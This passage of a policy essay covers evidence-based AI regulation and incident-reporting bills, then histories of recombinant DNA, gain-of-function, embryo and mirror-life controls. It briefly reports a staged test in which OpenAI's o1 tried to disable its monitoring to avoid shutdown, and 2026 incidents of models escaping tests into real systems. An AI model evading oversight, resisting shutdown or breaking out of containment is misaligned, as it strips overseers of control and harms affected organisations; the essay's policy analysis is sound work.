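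Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot makes openly prejudiced statements, and developers can train it to stop, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to find and tends to remain after training. Researchers have no data on unprecedented disasters until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

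Casper and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken funding from them. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which.

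Those ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not refute it. The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Nobody has measured which bias is larger. Better evidence would have to come from a source that neither companies nor campaigners select.

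### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell look to regulation as a source of evidence. Their argument depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a fair reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule supplies the missing information.

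The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A badly chosen threshold may stop a harmless project if the law bans models above it, but only creates some paperwork for a company if the law just requires developers to register those models.

They propose 15 goals, none of which depends on agreement about which AI risk matters most.

| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
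| Institutions | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models; a description of each model; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on use after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Access to the documents, redacted for the public and complete for the authorities; power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers |
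| Risk-mitigation practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Registration would apply even to models that a developer never intends to release, so it would cover research inside the company. The duties on risk assessment and computing resources would also cover that research, but the requirements to label content and report on use after release would not.

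Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025, before California enacted SB 53, its disclosure law for frontier developers. At that time, the EU met nine goals in full and five in part, while Canada and the UK each had an institute and nothing else on the list. No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

The claim that process rules place little burden on companies rests on argument rather than measurement. It relies partly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind having already promised to take some of the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. Those promises are little guide to the burden on a smaller company that crosses the threshold for the first time. Casper and his co-authors also call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible compared with the long list of risks from AI. It would be fairer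 to compare it with the part of those risks that the paperwork would remove, which could be small.

How much it removes depends on whether the documents are candid. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may use the document in court. A careful company therefore has a reason to record little unless the law requires more, and even then it may write many pages that reveal nothing. Outside scrutiny is supposed to prevent this, but commercial secrecy sometimes limits it, as when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research.

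### What tobacco, oil and the early internet have in common

Industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors print three requests for more evidence side by side and ask readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter on AI regulation that Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom. They are hard to tell apart. But we can infer little about motives from the resemblance, because an honest sceptic would use much the same words as a dishonest one.

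The tobacco comparison is weakest on scientific evidence of harm. After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. No comparable body of evidence on AI catastrophes is publicly known. The report explicitly avoids attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have published safety frameworks.

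A narrower lesson from tobacco does carry over: the company that makes a product usually learns of its dangers first, and outsiders need a way to check what it tells them. Tobacco also shows the risk of weak process rules. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous", which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger one.

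Several people who had signed the 2024 article worked on the California report, including Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers. The report counts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, along with observed harm. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode.

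The oil industry is its main example of foresight. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps. The early internet also had warnings. In 1976, researchers wrote that the complexity of operating systems made security very difficult to achieve. Policymakers mostly responded to one incident at a time. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace, and it remained in use as the internet became commercial.

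These cases show that early warnings can be right, but not how often they are. All the report's historical cases, which also include pesticides, building codes and seat belts, concern dangers that turned out to be real. The oil companies' forecasts were also based on physics, which makes them more like predictions of asteroid impacts than like forecasts about AI.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a staged test. In one, testers made it appear to OpenAI's o1 model that people were monitoring it and that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues conceded that such results probably showed no immediate danger, but thought them serious enough to justify oversight of testing and use inside the company. They noted that biosecurity rules already cover internal research, whether or not anything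 is released.

They also recorded how quickly the evidence had changed. Less than nine months after the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. A legislator who required strong evidence of harm in September 2024 would have had to reconsider by the following summer whether that evidence now existed.

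### Two federal bills to collect evidence

In 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would produce evidence about AI research without restricting it. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in late August. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, such as estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for the methods behind those estimates. Federal tests before a model's release would also have to measure its ability to do AI research.

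Harrigan's office said that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill would impose no new mandates on companies. That makes the bill easier to pass, but companies could still disclose selectively. A developer with alarming figures could decline to share them, so the government would learn most from the companies with the least worrying results.

The other bill's requirements are mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 25 June with no co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Two years earlier, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national AI incident reporting centre whose use would be voluntary for developers.

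Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would decide which models and developers it covers. A developer would then have seven days to report any of several kinds of event:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or resist being shut down;
- theft of a model's parameters, or a credible attempt at it;
- abilities that could seriously help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
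- an ability to speed up or automate AI research substantially;
- near misses in which luck, and not the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

The secretary could demand records and impose penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence.

Two details of the draft could leave important evidence unreported. A developer must report a model's ability to automate research only if the model shows it "when unprompted", but in a laboratory a researcher usually assigns the work. The draft also exempts some misbehaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it. A model that breaks out of a hacking test has arguably gone beyond what the test was meant to elicit, but a company's lawyers could argue that the exemption still applies.

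To encourage candour, the bill would keep reports out of public records and out of court cases against the developer. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or address a risk to national security or public safety. The exception for security and safety risks is broad enough that a company might doubt the protection. The secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about developers' supplemental reports and any reports of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Congress could still use what it learned to write new laws.

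Developers have some reason to expect that. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, Moran co-sponsored a much heavier measure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. One disclosure prompted it, without any federal reporting law. Casper and colleagues had already answered this fear, writing that evidence-based policy is supposed to work this way, with information persuading lawmakers to go further. Their answer is sound in democratic principle, but it gives a company no reason to volunteer the information, which is an argument for making reports compulsory.

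### Are the harms still hypothetical?

In their 2024 letter, Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In the incidents of summer 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real organisations. This weakened the broader claim that harm from AI research is only hypothetical, but it provided no evidence that models would cause mass casualties. A standard requiring at least one observed harm would now be met for containment failures, but not for biological attacks or a large-scale loss of control.

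The incidents also weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Escapes from tests now have precedents, and with enough reports a regulator could begin to estimate how often they happen, much as an insurer does with car accidents. But calculating a rate requires the total number of tests, which neither bill would provide. The AI Incident Reporting Act would collect failures and near misses, and the voluntary figures in the other bill concern how much research AI does. Unless regulators ask for the number of tests too, they could not tell whether a rise in incident reports meant that testing had become more dangerous or just more common.

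## What happened when biologists restricted gene splicing before its risks were known?

In 1974, molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, although the experiments had harmed nobody. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it each time they divide. The suspension is the closest precedent for restricting research because of a conjectured risk, and historians still disagree about how well it worked.

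### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from the SV40 virus into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that could make hamster cells multiply uncontrollably, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape and spread cancer among the public.

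Pollack telephoned Berg to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed his worries, then discussed them with colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later. Mertz had her own doubts. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she told Berg that she would not continue, and she thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

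Pollack had reason to doubt the laboratories' precautions. Biochemists had begun working with viruses as if they were chemical reagents, without microbiologists' safety habits. When Berg tested his staff's blood, he found antibodies to SV40 in every sample, which showed that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

Berg organised a first, smaller meeting on laboratory safety in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. There Francis Black of Yale warned about the drawbacks of precautions. He said that even if five or ten people died, that might be worth accepting for the lives that cancer research would save. His argument depended on any harm staying small, which Pollack doubted.

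### Two letters and a moratorium

Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory, and the technique was getting easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that a particular enzyme left sticky ends when it cut DNA, which made it simple to join any two pieces. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the method on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. They combined two plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and grew the product in *E. coli*.

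Boyer announced the result at a scientific conference in June 1973. Most attendees agreed that such molecules might be dangerous, and the meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee to study the problem. The academy turned to Berg. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes him as "really shocked".

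His committee published its answer in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics that they did not already carry;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

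They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

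Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. There was no penalty for ignoring it. Researchers probably complied partly because the letter left most of the field open and they could expect a decision on the pause within about seven months.

### The meeting at Asilomar

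About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. But most participants agreed that the bulk of the work should resume, with safeguards.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the principle behind those safeguards: containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants admitted that their first estimates would be intuitive, so they wanted protection to be strongest at the start and to change as people learned more.

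The participants ranked experiments by reasoning about their possible dangers. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed most likely to contain viruses that could infect people, so cloning random fragments of it would require a laboratory built for moderate risks and bacteria that grew poorly outside it. Cloning DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals would require only a low-risk laboratory. Ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough if the bacteria involved already exchanged genes in nature. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

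The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Researchers had previously had to choose between stopping and taking the risk, but now they could try to reduce the risk through engineering. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. But the strains were still under development, so this too was a forecast, and the participants insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them.

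### How the guidelines worked

The NIH issued guidelines in the summer of 1976 that were based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set one rating for physical containment and another for biological containment for each type of experiment.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
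| P3 | Negative air pressure in the whole laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also fed to animals to confirm its safety |

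The riskier experiments needed both physical and biological containment. With biological containment alone, if a researcher spilled 100 billion EK2 bacteria, about a thousand would be expected to survive.

Every institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to have its own biohazard committee, and the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee guided the system nationally. The rules were substantive, since they determined which experiments researchers could do and where, but the NIH imposed them as a condition of funding. It paid for the vast majority of these projects and could withdraw its support. Members of Congress proposed stronger legal controls, but none became law.

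### Cambridge writes its own rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged the guidelines almost as soon as they appeared. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and several of its own biologists objected on safety grounds. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local newspaper, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). At a hearing, he asked whether the research would not be safer in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities.

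The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board, whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976 while researchers from Harvard and MIT explained their plans, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. In early 1977 the city adopted the board's advice in an ordinance that banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines binding, and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees.

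The restrictions disrupted some researchers' work. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT and elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

Companies nevertheless came to prefer Cambridge. Biogen chose it in 1980 despite its stricter rules, because the dispute there was over and neighbouring towns might still have one. The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, which had no rules, but residents objected, the city refused a permit, and the company settled in Cambridge. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry by making local conditions predictable. Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance only partly explains their choice.

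In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and the mistake was discovered only when Biogen asked about moving in. Biogen then worked with the city on a new version. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted having to reapply for its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

### Learning about the feared hazards

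The participants at Asilomar had listed questions nobody could answer: how long laboratory bacteria survived outside, whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them, and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so they needed help from infection specialists.

The participants wanted this research to have high priority, and the findings over the next few years were reassuring. A report from a meeting at Ascot in England, which the US government printed in March 1978, judged the hazard to the general community too small to matter in practice. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers' growing experience with engineered genes also showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected.

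Other evidence came from basic research unrelated to safety. In 1977 biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and other higher organisms. A cell has to edit them out before it can use the gene. Bacteria appeared to lack the machinery for this, so they were less likely to be able to put a natural animal gene to any use, harmful or not.

The guidelines included a procedure for amending them. By late 1978, little more than two years after issuing them, the NIH was relaxing the rules for DNA from higher organisms. Much of the reassuring evidence came from research that the guidelines had allowed to continue, so a complete halt would have delayed some of it.

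### Reach, conduct and burden

The guidelines restricted commercial research least, because they did not bind companies that took no federal funds. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that such companies complied voluntarily, but the race to produce human insulin suggests that some also found ways around the restrictions. Under the guidelines, cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in one, so the company had chemists assemble an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a founder of Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and took his experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare research centre in Britain.

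Genentech's use of a synthetic gene could look like evasion of the guidelines. It could also show that they worked, because they targeted unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and a gene that chemists build to a known sequence doesn't contain any. Yi quotes one of those chemists, Arthur Riggs, as saying that the controversy changed the plan.

The guidelines did change the conduct of researchers who were bound by them, but not reliably. In early 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours began to circulate. To an observer in Boyer's laboratory at about that time, it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". A system that relied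 on scientists to report themselves would have missed an unknown number of similar cases.

The burden is harder to judge. Microbiologists such as Stanley Falkow complained that virologists had dominated the discussions and that the strictest prohibitions then fell on people who worked with microorganisms. The hazards turned out to be small, so almost any restriction looks excessive in hindsight. But people in 1975 could not know that, and the guidelines were fairly easy to loosen. They resemble the early restriction in the worked example that had little chance of becoming permanent. That restriction was a better choice than waiting, even though it would usually prove unnecessary.

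### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by excluding discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. He thought the latter involved values and politics that would obscure the technical questions. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who proposed discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not. Nobody attended from Science for the People, a left-wing group that had called for public participation in the decisions.

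Commercial interests were present but mostly hidden from the public. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. Both men had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety. Cohen later defended the patent by saying that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their licences. That might have extended the guidelines to companies they didn't otherwise cover, but Yi finds little evidence that the technology was effectively regulated during the cloning races that followed.

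A narrow agenda made agreement possible in under four days, but it left out weapons, the most serious omission. One of the meeting's working groups considered military use perhaps the greatest hazard and drafted a call for a treaty against it. The organisers left the call out of the final statement, deferring to participants who saw this as a matter of free inquiry. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had by then begun a programme called FERMENT to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

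A stronger statement probably would not have stopped FERMENT. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting, and continued the programme anyway. Still, Asilomar was not a success in controlling the most dangerous use of the technique, since its organisers did not try to control it. The agenda for the fiftieth anniversary meeting in 2025 did include biological weapons, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

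### The dispute over what Asilomar proved

In one of several anniversary reassessments, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall call the guidelines a remarkable success. They say scientists acted cautiously while the risks were uncertain and loosened the rules as they learned more, and the research went on to produce insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Berg thought that early caution might have helped the technology succeed, partly by calming public fears.

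Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, doubts that the calm lasted. He argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy at first but later caused distrust. The events in Cambridge support the weaker claim that expert agreement did not settle the matter for the public. Whether Asilomar caused lasting distrust is much harder to establish, because people have since had many other reasons to distrust biotechnology.

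A third group of historians disputes that scientists governed themselves at all. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, they describe self-policing as a small part of a longer negotiation in which Cambridge and other towns examined the federal rules and often went beyond them. They have a good case, since Cambridge's rules covered companies, which the biologists' own system left out. But the biologists raised the alarm first, three years before any of these towns acted. Connecticut Public (2025) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who helped organise the anniversary meeting, as calling Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

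The absence of a disaster does not prove any of these readings, because the record would look the same whether the rules prevented an epidemic or there was never one to prevent. The times when containment failed are more informative. Besides the breach at UCSF, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in 1982, and the histories of these episodes mention no illness from either. Researchers then repeated this kind of work on a vast scale under looser rules without producing the epidemics that people had feared. The guidelines therefore probably prevented little or no disease. Their value was that they let most of the research continue before anyone could have known this.

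## How have governments controlled later biology that could do great harm?

The NIH began loosening its gene-splicing guidelines within three years because the evidence was reassuring. Later controls on biology have been less orderly. Since 2012 the US government has issued six sets of rules on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and scientists still dispute which experiments the rules cover. Controls on human embryos and on orders for synthetic DNA use simpler tests, but their simplicity has caused other problems.

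### Bird flu and the first four rules

In 2011 two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Experiments like these, which give an organism new abilities, are called gain-of-function research. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

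The government issued its first rule in March 2012, during the halt. The rule covered federally funded work on 15 listed agents and toxins. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experiments that made a listed agent more lethal or easier to transmit had to go through a review. If milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the work or end its funding.

Accidents prompted the second rule. In 2014 staff at federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The Scientist reported that the government then stopped funding new studies meant to give new functions to influenza viruses or to SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them by the time the pause ended in December 2017.

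Under the system that replaced the pause, a panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals, but it saw only those the funding agencies sent it. It reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

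NIH-funded experiments with SARS-like bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology never reached the panel. The NIH said the definition didn't cover the experiments because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. People still dispute whether such research had anything to do with the covid-19 pandemic. Either way, the definition depended on knowledge that the experiments were partly meant to supply.

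In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the range of studies requiring special review, though by less than it had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky work. The policy still left agencies to choose which of their own projects to send for review. According to Britschgi, the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

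Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that the American system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. However, even a rigorous review achieves little if hardly any projects undergo it.

### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and to have a new policy ready by early September. The definition of this research the University of Maine sent its researchers covered work that made any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In July the NIH suspended 40 projects.

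About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting in Science. Others studied antibodies and used no pathogen directly. Almost none involved virology, the field that had prompted the order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wants strict limits, accused the NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting their projects. Ebright's account of their motives is an opponent's, but people on both sides of the dispute criticised the list.

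The new policy arrived more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent deadlier or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct agent. The NIH's director announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

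A single independent body reviews proposals for research that might lead to one of these outcomes, and should answer within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report the change can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

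Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described a pause on the research that the NIH had identified, to last until the agency set its own requirements.

| Rule | Research covered | Known effect on projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins | No public total |
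| 2014 pause | New functions for influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 halted, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017 review | Enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic | A handful reviewed, almost all unchanged |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | None, if suspended before it took effect |
| 2025 order | Any agent made more harmful or transmissible | 40 suspended in July 2025 |
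| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes in any biological agent | Earlier suspensions continued in November |

### Why the definitions kept failing

A list of named agents is easy to apply, but it leaves out every pathogen that nobody has thought to add. The 2026 policy therefore covers all biological agents and defines danger by outcome. But scientists often change a virus to find out what the change does, and the immunologist Gigi Gronvall objected that researchers can't always predict the result of an experiment.

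The policy tried to solve this with a test of whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Tokson used almost the same threshold for AI catastrophes, and it has the same weakness here because two competent reviewers may set it at different levels. A footnote adds that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

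The kinds of experiments considered dangerous have changed less than these disputes suggest. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven categories had already appeared in a 2004 report. The larger problem was that funding agencies applied them, despite having an interest in clearing projects they wanted to support. In 2025 the NIH's staff had to classify their own projects within weeks. An independent body removes the agencies' conflict of interest, although researchers still make the first declaration about their own work.

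None of the six rules banned privately funded research. Universities that take federal life-science money must now report privately funded work of this kind each year, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. It also exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern.

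### A limit of fourteen days

Regulators can apply the British limit on embryo research without predicting an experiment's outcome. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider, among other things, how long scientists might keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory. People disagreed about the moral status of embryos, and biology could not settle the matter because development is continuous. In 1984 the committee recommended a limit of 14 days. At about 14 days, the primitive streak appears, which is the first visible sign of the body's axis, and the embryo loses its ability to split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and backed it with licences and criminal penalties. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

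Days are easy to count, so researchers and inspectors rarely had to argue about what the 14-day rule meant. The rule also restricted little research at first, because nobody could keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. Its first real test came in 2016, when teams in Britain and the US grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then ended their experiments to respect the limit.

Once the 14-day limit began to restrict research, scientists asked to move it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the absolute 14-day limit from its guidelines, and in 2024 Britain's licensing authority recommended 28 days. The law also did not clearly cover the embryo-like structures that researchers had learned to make from stem cells. The 14-day rule still lasted for decades with very little scientific agreement behind it. But it was a compromise about values, and almost any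 definite number could have served that purpose. A numerical limit on hazardous research is harder to set, because the number must also correspond to the danger.

### The edited twins

Heritable gene editing changes DNA that a child can pass on to later generations. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this but carried no criminal penalties.

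In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent transmission from the girls' father, who had the virus, by washing sperm, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give protection. A Chinese court found that his team had forged ethics documents. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but they did not alert the public.

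The court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos.

The norm had probably deterred scientists who cared about their colleagues' opinion, but not one who hoped to become famous by being first. Nobody who learned of the plan had a clear duty to report it. Punishment afterwards was still useful because the direct harm was limited to the twins and a third child born in 2019, but it would be a poor remedy for an experiment that released a contagious virus.

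### Mirror life

Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least another decade. In December of that year, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, argued in the journal Science that nobody should create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

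The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had no accident to point to, so they reasoned from how immunity works. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, and they would recognise mirror molecules poorly. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble attacking mirror bacteria. If a mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. However, such nutrients may be too scarce, or some immune defences may still work. Researchers can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules, but testing all of it would require making the organism itself.

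A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the policy's banned outcomes, which Wain-Hobson welcomed. But no government had yet banned the work by law. According to 虎嗅网's translation, scientists were divided, and some called a ban premature.

The footnote applies only to federally funded work, and it doesn't specify how far researchers may go before they are creating an organism. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 group wanted that research to continue. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, would help produce such drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The US review body may have to decide such cases one at a time.

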